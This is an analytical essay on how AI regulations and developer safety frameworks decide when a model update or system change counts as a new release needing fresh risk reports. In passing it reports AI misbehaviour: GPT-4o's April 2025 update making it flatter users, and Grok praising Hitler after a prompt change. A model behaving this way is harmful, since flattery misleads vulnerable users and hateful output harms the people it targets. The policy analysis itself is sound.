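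It can be unclear whether the provider or an outsider modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, for example, the weights never leave the developer's servers. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A contractor working on the provider's behalf counts as the provider.

### Counting compute in California and New York

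California's SB 53 counts operations cumulatively instead of using a lifecycle rule. Its threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, counts operations the same way.

An update can therefore bring a model under these laws for the first time. If a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and 3×10^25 for post-training, the total is 1.1×10^26, and the post-trained version is a frontier model although the pre-trained one was not. Operations count toward the total even if the training is split into several rounds. But the total determines only whether a model is large enough to be a frontier model. Further training cannot bring it back below the threshold, and whether an upgrade needs a new report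 depends on whether the model has been "substantially modified".

California's SB 53 treats companies that modify another developer's model differently than the EU does. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute. Suppose the original developer used 1.2×10^26 operations to train an open-weight model, and a second company trains it for another 5×10^25. The additional training is more than a third of the original, so in the EU the second company is presumed to be the provider of a new model. In California it is not a frontier developer, because it used only half the threshold amount itself, and it does not have to file a report.

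Most distilled models fall below all of these thresholds. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the parent model, but it does count the compute used to generate training data with the parent, unless those data are publicly accessible. Suppose training the parent took 2×10^26 operations, generating the examples took 10^24, and training the small model took 4×10^24. The small model's total is 5×10^24, which is half the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a twentieth of the American threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact warrant it, whereas SB 53 gives California's authorities no comparable power over individual models.

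New York's legislature had tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul and the legislature dropped the clause when they rewrote the act to match California's law, whose definition of a frontier model does not mention distillation. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states. The change spares companies from applying two definitions, and a distilled model is usually weaker than its parent, which may already have a report. But the parent's report does not cover any safety training lost in distillation, and if another company did the distilling, the parent's developer may never have tested the smaller model.

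## How much change makes a new release

Under a timing rule based on the amount of change, V3 and R1 can count as different releases even though they share a pre-training run, but someone has to decide how much change makes a new release.

### "Substantially modified" in state law

California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and later acts in New York and Illinois use the same phrase. SB 53 defines "deploy", "frontier model" and "property", but not "substantially modified". The later acts follow it closely and also seem to leave the term undefined.

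California could have reused a definition from AB 2013, its older law on training data, in SB 53. Under AB 2013, an update is a substantial modification if it materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. Most of the GPT-4o updates would probably meet that test, since OpenAI made them to change how the model performed. But the definition applies only within AB 2013, and a court would not have to read SB 53 the same way.

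SB 53 lets developers decide when a modified model needs new disclosures. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and it must comply with that framework. If it promised a new report whenever a model's score on a biology test rose by five points, it would have to publish one each time that happened. It would be much harder to show that a developer had broken a promise to weigh all relevant factors, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. Frontier developers with revenues of $500 million or less must publish reports but not frameworks, so they don't have to explain how they decide.

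JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises developers to define "substantial modification" in internal policy, with reference to fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's framework under SB 53, doesn't define the term. It does provide for lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which may include the release of an updated model, to find out whether the model's report needs updating. OpenAI may regard these tests as its way of meeting the Californian requirement. But the framework says only that OpenAI "may" run them "from time to time", and it doesn't specify what result would make a new report necessary in California.

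Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, OpenAI has published a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, but only short notes for the Instant updates. That doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI may have judged the changes insubstantial, or the Instant models may have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in which case the law doesn't cover them, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

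In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that did have a report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI believes it complied and said that a statement in the report clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had followed its own policy. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A complaint about a missing report would be harder to bring, because the watchdog would first have to show that the model had changed enough to need one.

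### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

Whether a release triggers disclosure can depend on one word, as OpenAI's use of "frontier" showed in 2025. On 14 April it began selling GPT-4.1 through its API without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. A day later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". These positions are consistent only because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models.

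When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT in May, it argued that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3, a reasoning model that already had a system card. This argument is reasonable for capability, because if a company has found the risks of a stronger model acceptable, a weaker one is unlikely to help an attacker much more. It is less convincing for behaviour, since a weaker model can have worse safeguards or behave in ways the stronger one does not.

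SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring a report for any new model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, even if the developer has a better one. A developer can still avoid a report by deciding that it has made an insubstantial update to an old model.

### The EU's test: does the safety case still hold?

Under the EU's lifecycle rule, every later checkpoint from a provider's training run counts as the same model, so a European duty to reassess can't depend on whether an update is a new model. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) bases the duty on the developer's argument for the model's safety. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter write a Model Report for the AI Office on each model with systemic risk. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

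Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (what its circumstances let it do). Under the Code, such a change can come from further post-training, access to additional tools or more inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer). A serious incident or a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results can also be grounds for an update, even if the model hasn't changed.

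In general, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish updating its report. But if the signatory's own deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, it must complete both the new report and a full risk assessment before the change reaches the market. A full assessment normally includes tests by independent outside evaluators, and the Code suggests giving testing teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A change big enough to require a new report therefore has to wait about four weeks, unless the signatory starts testing before it has finished training.

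A calendar rule supplements this test. Signatories must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip it in three situations:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update;
- the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
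- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

The schedule depends on a model's capability, not its number of users, so an older model can drop off it while millions of people still use it.

Signatories may complete an assessment before they report it to the AI Office. They have five business days after approving an updated report to give the Office access to it. They may also delay a report or an update by up to 15 business days if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they promptly send an interim version. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but the detailed test results can come later. Some updates may be withdrawn before the report is due. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o four days after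 the rollout began, before even the five-day period would have ended.

### Similarly safe models

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, developers can skip some of this work when a model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. The developer chooses a "safe reference model" and compares the new model with it, one systemic risk at a time. The new model must meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee a materially different way for the risk to occur. Second, the new model's scores on lightweight benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Third, the models must have no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially. Developers may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.

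A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates and needn't publish a summary of the report on the model. The public may therefore learn little about how the developer made the comparison.

The reference model must itself have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. If version A meets these conditions and version B skips part of the assessment because it is similarly safe, the developer must compare version C with A rather than B. The one exception is that a model on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never had such an assessment, provided that the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

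### Triggers in the developers' own frameworks

Developers' early safety policies set numerical thresholds for re-evaluating models. In a draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to repeat its evaluations whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, so a better method can raise it even when the training uses little computing power. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase since the last fully assessed model, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

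Anthropic had trouble working with these numbers. Its public history of the policy includes an October 2024 review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It had also promised a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous. In one domain, its evaluations were not explicitly designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic concluded that it could not yet predict such margins confidently with its techniques.

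Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets the timing of risk reporting mostly by the calendar and the company's judgement. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy does not quantify "significantly". Each periodic report covers the models in public use on a single date, no more than 30 days before publication. A small update could therefore wait about seven months to appear in a report, and one that Anthropic launched and withdrew between two such dates might never appear.

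OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows Measure 7.6, but some of its wording is weaker. Under the Code, a company must deliver an updated report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI undertakes to "determine whether to update" its report every six months. The Code's first exception applies only if capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's applies if capabilities "have not materially changed", so OpenAI could skip an update after a small gain in capability, or after a large change in behaviour without one. The published document is only a summary of the framework OpenAI uses for the Code, and the full version may be closer to the Code's wording. Either way, signatories must meet the Code's terms whatever their own documents contain.

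### Small updates that add up

A threshold of change also needs a starting point for the comparison. Suppose a rule requires a full assessment whenever an update raises a model's risk score by 10% or more, and a developer makes five updates that each raise it by 4%. If the developer compares each version with the one before, no update reaches the threshold. But the increases compound, so after the fifth update the model scores about 22% higher than the last fully assessed version (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22).

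| Version | Risk score | Change from the previous version | Change from the last fully assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fully assessed | 100.0 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 104.0 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Update 2 | 108.2 | 4% | 8.2% |
| Update 3 | 112.5 | 4% | 12.5%, so a full assessment is due |
| Update 4 | 117.0 | 4% | 4.0% |
| Update 5 | 121.7 | 4% | 8.2% |

If the developer instead compares each version with the last fully assessed one, the third update exceeds the threshold, and 112.5 becomes the new baseline. With weekly updates of the same size, the first method would let the score grow to nearly eight times its original value in a year without a full assessment.

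Measuring from the last assessed version also works better when tests are imprecise. If a test can't reliably detect a difference of less than 5%, each 4% step looks like no change, but a 22% difference from the last assessed version is much easier to detect.

This method has drawbacks. The developer has to keep the old version and either run new tests on it or rely on old results that may no longer be comparable. A trivial update can trigger a full assessment because earlier updates used up the allowance, which may tempt a developer to hold back a useful fix until its next big launch. But these drawbacks seem much less serious than having a limit that a developer can avoid by splitting a large change into smaller updates.

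The Code mostly measures change from the last assessment. A change is judged by whether it might undermine the justification in the latest Model Report, and a model that skipped the full process cannot become the reference for the next one. Small gains also count cumulatively towards Anthropic's off-cycle trigger, because the comparison is with models whose risks the company has publicly analysed. At the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic went further and made that model a fixed reference point, promising a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" its capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

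California's SB 53 is less clear. A "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" could mean one that differs substantially from the previous version, or from the version described in the last transparency report. The law doesn't rule out the first reading, but the second fits its purpose better, since the public could otherwise be left with a report on a model that no longer exists.

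### Would any of these thresholds have caught the GPT-4o update?

The compute triggers would almost certainly have missed the April 2025 update, because a routine round of post-training is very unlikely to double a model's effective compute, let alone quadruple it. A three-month or six-month timer would have done slightly better, because it would have required at least one new assessment during GPT-4o's first eleven months in ChatGPT, though not necessarily of the April version.

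Triggers based on capability would have missed the update too, because it made GPT-4o more flattering but not significantly more capable. A change in behaviour alone doesn't trigger either Anthropic's off-cycle rule or OpenAI's version of the six-monthly exception. Even if GPT-4o had been large enough for SB 53 to cover it, OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the update required a report. It expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it would probably have decided that no report was due.

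Measure 7.6 comes closest, because it covers material changes in propensities through further post-training. But it applies only if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that such a change undermines its safety case. Before launch, OpenAI had little evidence beyond its testers' unease. Appendix 2 has the same weakness, since it refers to "known differences" between models, and a company doesn't know about differences it hasn't tested for.

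Flattery might not have counted as a systemic risk either. Harmful manipulation is one of the Code's specified risks, but that category concerns the "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs or behaviour, and a chatbot that praises a bad business plan does not obviously fit. OpenAI could still have included the danger to vulnerable users, because signatories have to consider risks to public mental health when they draw up their list of risks.

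The choice of baseline might have mattered more than the size of the threshold. Comparing the April version with the March one would have missed any flattery the March update had already added. A comparison with an earlier, fully assessed version could have revealed the whole change, if someone had measured sycophancy.

### The case for a vague standard

There are some good reasons to keep the standard vague. Nobody can list in advance all the changes that will make a model more dangerous, and a numerical threshold that seems sensible this year may be useless after the next advance in training. Anthropic concluded from the first year of its own policy that it needed to make the policy more flexible. A precise threshold also lets developers stay just below it, so a company facing a 10% threshold might aim for 9%. Under a vague standard, the company has to consider whether a regulator would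 agree with its judgment. And if every small repair required a new risk summary, developers would have a reason to delay repairs.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. In the same statement, it called for a federal law requiring developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified". In a later proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested requiring a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability". The new wording is no more precise, and it is narrower, because a model can become more deceptive or more flattering without gaining a capability.

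A vague standard works best when somebody other than the developer eventually decides what it means. Under the Code, a regulator receives the reports and can question a company's judgement, and the six-monthly rule limits how long a mistaken judgement can last. SB 53 has no comparable deadline for public reports on updated models. The attorney general could sue over a missing report and ask a court to interpret the phrase, but would first need to learn that the model had changed.

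California has not assigned a regulator to define "substantially modified". An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature. The first recommendations, from the state's Department of Technology, are due by 1 January 2027. The department must aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify, but the only terms it has to review are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

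## Changes that leave the model's weights alone

All these thresholds compare one version of a model with another, but a developer can also change what users get without changing the weights. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery changed only the system prompt. A definition of release based only on the model misses such changes, some of which are large.

### The model and the system

In the narrow sense, a model is a set of weights, which can't do anything until software runs them. The products people know as ChatGPT and Claude are systems, made up of a model and everything the developer has put around it. One new sentence in the system prompt can affect every answer. Tools let the model search the web, run programs or operate a computer. A model that could only describe how to break into a server can try to do it once it has tools. Memory gives the model notes from earlier conversations,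 so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

A model given more inference compute can try more approaches and check more of its work before it replies. A router decides which of several models receives a message. Filters, often separate small models called classifiers, block dangerous requests or send them to a weaker model. The serving software spreads the weights across many chips and picks each token using the probabilities that the model computes. A developer can change any of these without changing the hash of the model file.

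### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a version of its chatbot, Grok, that replies to posts on Musk's social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the bot's system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as business software. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process. The company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). After the May incident, it promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

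The July failure was worse. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an xAI update to code that feeds the bot brought back old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI said it found the cause using ablations, or tests with parts of the instructions removed. xAI blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo hateful threads.

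xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk also blamed the model. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Both explanations could be partly right, since the same instructions might have done less harm with different weights.

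Under a definition based on the model, neither change was a release. A timing rule would have applied to Grok 4, the new model that xAI launched days after the July failure, but not to the change that caused it. Under a definition based on the system, each incident involved two releases, the original change and its repair. Publishing the prompts was a partial remedy at best. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, which the company updated by hand.

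### Faults in serving Claude

In August and September 2025 Claude's answers got worse for some users, although Anthropic had not meant to change them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three overlapping bugs. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Starting on 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

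The other two bugs affected how tokens were chosen. From 25 August, a faulty configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic also rewrote the code that selects tokens, which exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This fault sometimes excluded the most probable token. Neither bug affected customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services, so the quality of the same model depended partly on where a customer bought access.

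Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, the company announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

Calling this a new release would be strange, because a developer can't report an accident 30 days in advance. But Anthropic had deployed the new token-selection code deliberately, as an improvement. A system-level definition that covers only intended changes in behaviour would miss this one, while a definition that covers all deliberate code changes would include a great deal of routine maintenance.

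### ChatGPT's router

The switching that ChatGPT subscribers noticed in September 2025 changed which model's weights generated their answers. OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". It wrote that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the router worked message by message and switched models only temporarily. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn it off.

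Routing a message to a model that is already on sale doesn't release a new model, even though the user chose a different one. But The Decoder reported that users also found a destination called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The name doesn't show whether this was a separate checkpoint or an existing one with different instructions. If it was a separate checkpoint, OpenAI released it by sending it messages from people who had never selected it.

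OpenAI also updated the default model itself on 3 October to help ChatGPT recognise and support people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reports that the update reduced responses falling short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The router and the update had much the same purpose, but a rule about changes to a model would apply only to the update.

### One model, two test scores

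System changes can affect capability as well as behaviour. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules and goals of small game-like environments. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, connects each model to the games through a harness, the software that controls what the model can do and what it remembers between moves. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

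ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has fuller results for a model that OpenAI released two months earlier. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize tested the model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

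| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score with the standard harness but hardly changed it with the adapted one. The best adapted run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000, so higher spending doesn't explain the extra points. At low effort, changing the harness added 80 percentage points, more than reinforcement learning added to DeepSeek's V3-Base on its mathematics test, though the two tests are not comparable.

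GPT-6.2 Astra was still one release, because the two scores come from different ways of running one model. It is less clear whether a model remains one release when the developer adds such features later. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI then ran it through its own API with the two memory features and reported a higher score than Opus 5, Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A developer that added features like these six months after launch could give customers a far more capable product without changing the model described in its report.

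### Two products from one set of weights

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and describes them as "the same underlying model" (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. In most Claude applications, Fable's safeguards send flagged cybersecurity queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For cybersecurity, the page gives only Mythos's scores.

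Anthropic's previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was two releases by product name but one by weights. The *System Card* (2026) covers both in one document and calls them "two configurations" of one model. The EU's Code would allow a single Model Report even if they counted as separate models, provided that nobody could understand the risk work on one without reference to the other. A single report makes sense here as long as it treats each product's risks separately. Fable's safety depends on filters that catch dangerous queries, while Mythos's depends on Anthropic's choice of customers.

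The order of events matters more than the number of products. Suppose Anthropic had launched only Fable in November and then switched off its filters for everyone in January. The public would have gained the most dangerous abilities in January, but under a definition based on weights, the release would have happened in November.

Anthropic has made smaller changes of this kind. After launching Fable 5 in June 2026, it adjusted the biology safeguards to block fewer harmless queries. It also changed a safeguard on AI development so that flagged requests went to an Opus model, and revised the system card to describe the change. Few users would have noticed such adjustments. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

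### Should "release" refer to the system?

Most existing definitions refer only to the model. These include the report rules in California, New York and Illinois, the American executive order, and the EU's concept of placement on the market as applied to general-purpose AI. A court could perhaps decide that new tools "substantially modify" a model, but a new system prompt would probably not count. California's older law on training data does cover changes to systems, but it requires only documentation of that data, which a new prompt or filter doesn't affect.

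The EU's Code covers more of the system than its wording about models suggests. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to include the system prompt in the Model Report, so the AI Office can see the model's instructions at the time of the report. Under Measure 7.6, later changes to the prompt, tools or inference compute require an updated report only if they materially undermine the company's safety case. The prompt edit behind Grok's remarks about South Africa might not have done that.

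The argument for defining release at the level of the system is that people use a product rather than bare weights, and its abilities and safeguards depend on everything around the model. Developers also advertise the product as a whole. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% score from the adapted harness as the model's own. OpenAI has also argued that benchmarks always measure the technical setup along with the model. These positions would make it hard for the company to maintain that only the weights matter when a report is due.

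The objection is that every prompt edit would then count as a release. A developer that edited its prompt twice a week would make more than 100 releases a year. If each release required a 30-day wait, xAI would have had to keep Grok offline for a month or leave the faulty lines in place. Memory makes the system slightly different for each user, and a router can change it from one message to the next. Companies that build products on someone else's model write their own prompts and add tools, so thousands of them might have to file reports on a model they can't inspect.

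This objection defeats a rule that counts every change to the system, but a rule could count only some changes. A rule could also keep defining a release by the model and require the developer to test that model in the strongest setup it can reasonably foresee, with every tool, the most inference compute and no filters. The report would then already cover most later additions. For GPT-6 Astra, the relevant ARC-AGI-3 score would be 99.9%, not 62.7%. Tests of Mythos would show what Fable could do if its filters failed.

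Testing the strongest setup works less well for behaviour, because no developer can try every instruction that an employee might later add. It also doesn't settle what should happen when a developer removes a safeguard, since the report's finding that the risks were acceptable may have depended on that safeguard. Removing a major filter is the system change that most deserves to count as a new release, because it can suddenly give the public dangerous abilities and happens far less often than a prompt edit.

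## Which kinds of outside access count as release

Fable's filters matter because anyone can sign up for Fable. Without them, the same model may be safe enough if only a few dozen vetted companies can use it, so a definition of release also has to specify whose access counts. The EU counts the first commercial supply to anyone in the Union. California, New York and Illinois count access by any third party, unless that access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. China counts services offered to the public. All of these definitions cover an ordinary public launch, but they often differ on whether access before the launch counts.

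### "Placing on the market" in the EU

Under the AI Act, a developer places a model on the market only once, when it first makes the model available in the Union. The Act defines making available as commercial supply "for distribution or use", whether paid or free. The definition has no minimum number of customers and doesn't mention general availability.

In its guidelines, the European Commission lists nine examples. Eight of them involve outside access, and a developer places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the Union in any of these ways:

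- through an API or a cloud computing service;
- in a software library or package;
- as a download from a public repository, or as a physical copy;
- by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure;
- inside a chatbot on the web or an app from an app store.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer places its model on the market when it first supplies the model to another company in the Union that builds on it. One customer therefore seems to be enough, though the Commission still judges each case on its facts. The guidelines' ninth example also covers some internal uses.

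Developers can look for an exemption in two places. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". But that exclusion ends at placement, so it can't settle whether a preview counts as placement. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, is more useful, and the guidelines refer readers to it. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing or validation has not yet placed them on the market. A developer could argue that a preview checkpoint is a pre-production unit. That argument is plausible when the checkpoint goes to a security firm paid to find faults in the model, but much less so when it goes to customers who use it for their ordinary work.

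### "Deploy" in the three state laws

California's SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This is broader than the EU's wording, since the access needn't be commercial and the third party can be anywhere. But the definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", which removes much of that breadth.

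The relevant purpose seems to be the developer's, because the developer makes the model available. The user's reasons would then matter only as evidence of the developer's purpose. The exclusion also applies only to evaluation of the frontier model itself. A bank that uses a preview to look for security flaws in its own software is evaluating the software, so its access should count as deployment.

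New York's final RAISE Act and the Illinois act follow this definition closely. But the version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, and its exception for evaluation didn't require evaluation to be the primary purpose.

New York also imposes a duty on developers that starts before any release. As the law firm Davis Polk explains, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so the department will know which companies have such models but not when they plan to release them. The department can also adopt regulations, which may let it clarify what counts as deployment. In California, the courts would have to clarify this.

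The penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, according to JD Supra, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company of that size can afford to risk a fine by interpreting "evaluation" broadly.

### China's filing duty

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most chatbots can, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

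An older set of rules on algorithms requires the provider to file within ten working days after the service starts. In practice, the authorities have expected providers of large chatbots to get clearance before they launch. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and let in business customers and people with invitations. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after the government had cleared it. During the 168-day preview, Baidu could use users' reactions to improve the model.

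Updates can bring new duties in two ways. If the details on file change, the provider has ten working days to amend them. Under security assessment rules from 2018, the provider must also carry out a new assessment if the service's influence on public opinion changes greatly, either because new technology has greatly changed how it works or because its user numbers have risen sharply. Few other rules treat growth in the audience as a reason to reassess an unchanged product. But the provider decides whether a change is big enough, and may do the assessment itself. The rules are also mainly about controlling content, so an update that made a model much better at finding software flaws might not require a new assessment.

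### Is an A/B test an "evaluation"?

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 1% of its 500 million users for two weeks and compares their reactions with everyone else's. This resembles evaluation in that the developer will use the results to decide whether to launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But the five million people in the test are using a working product for homework, medical questions and code, and most don't know they are testing anything.

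SB 53's wording helps the developer here, because the purpose that counts is probably the developer's own. But the word "primary" limits this argument. A court could ask whether the test had a fixed end, whether the developer was really prepared not to launch, and whether the test included more people than the measurement required.

A standard sample-size formula gives a rough answer to the last question. If a share p of users react favourably to a model, detecting a difference of d between the old and new versions takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² people in each group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If p is 50%, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 40,000 people in each group, or 0.008% of the service's users. A group of five million can reveal a difference of about 0.09 points. With 25% of users, the developer could detect a difference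 of 0.02 points, but a difference that small would hardly ever affect a decision to launch, so a rollout of that size mostly serves to deliver the model.

Rare faults can justify a bigger test. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one user in ten million, a developer needs about 30 million users. But the developer would have to be looking for such faults, and an A/B test of thumbs-up ratings doesn't check for them. Awkwardly, the argument also implies that the rarer the fault, the more people the developer may expose to it before publishing anything.

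A small randomised test with an end date therefore probably falls within the exception. A staged rollout probably doesn't, even at 5%, because the developer has already decided to supply the model and is only checking that nothing breaks.

The EU's definition has no exception for evaluation by ordinary users. If a developer tests a new model in a chatbot that Europeans use, it has arguably placed the model on the market as soon as the first of them gets an answer. This question arises only for a new training run, because under the lifecycle rule, testing a later checkpoint from the same run as a model already on the market can't be a *first* making available.

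OpenAI seems to date a model's placement on the EU market from its public launch. It declared 11 December 2025 as the placement date for GPT-5.2, which was also the day of the public launch. The launch announcement cited results from companies that had already tried the model, including Notion, Box and Zoom. Those companies are American, so OpenAI may have supplied nobody in the Union before the launch, but the declared date doesn't show whether it did.

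### Leaderboards and the "experimental" label

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers use it to test unreleased models, often under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta then advertised the score of a version tuned for conversation but offered a different version for download.

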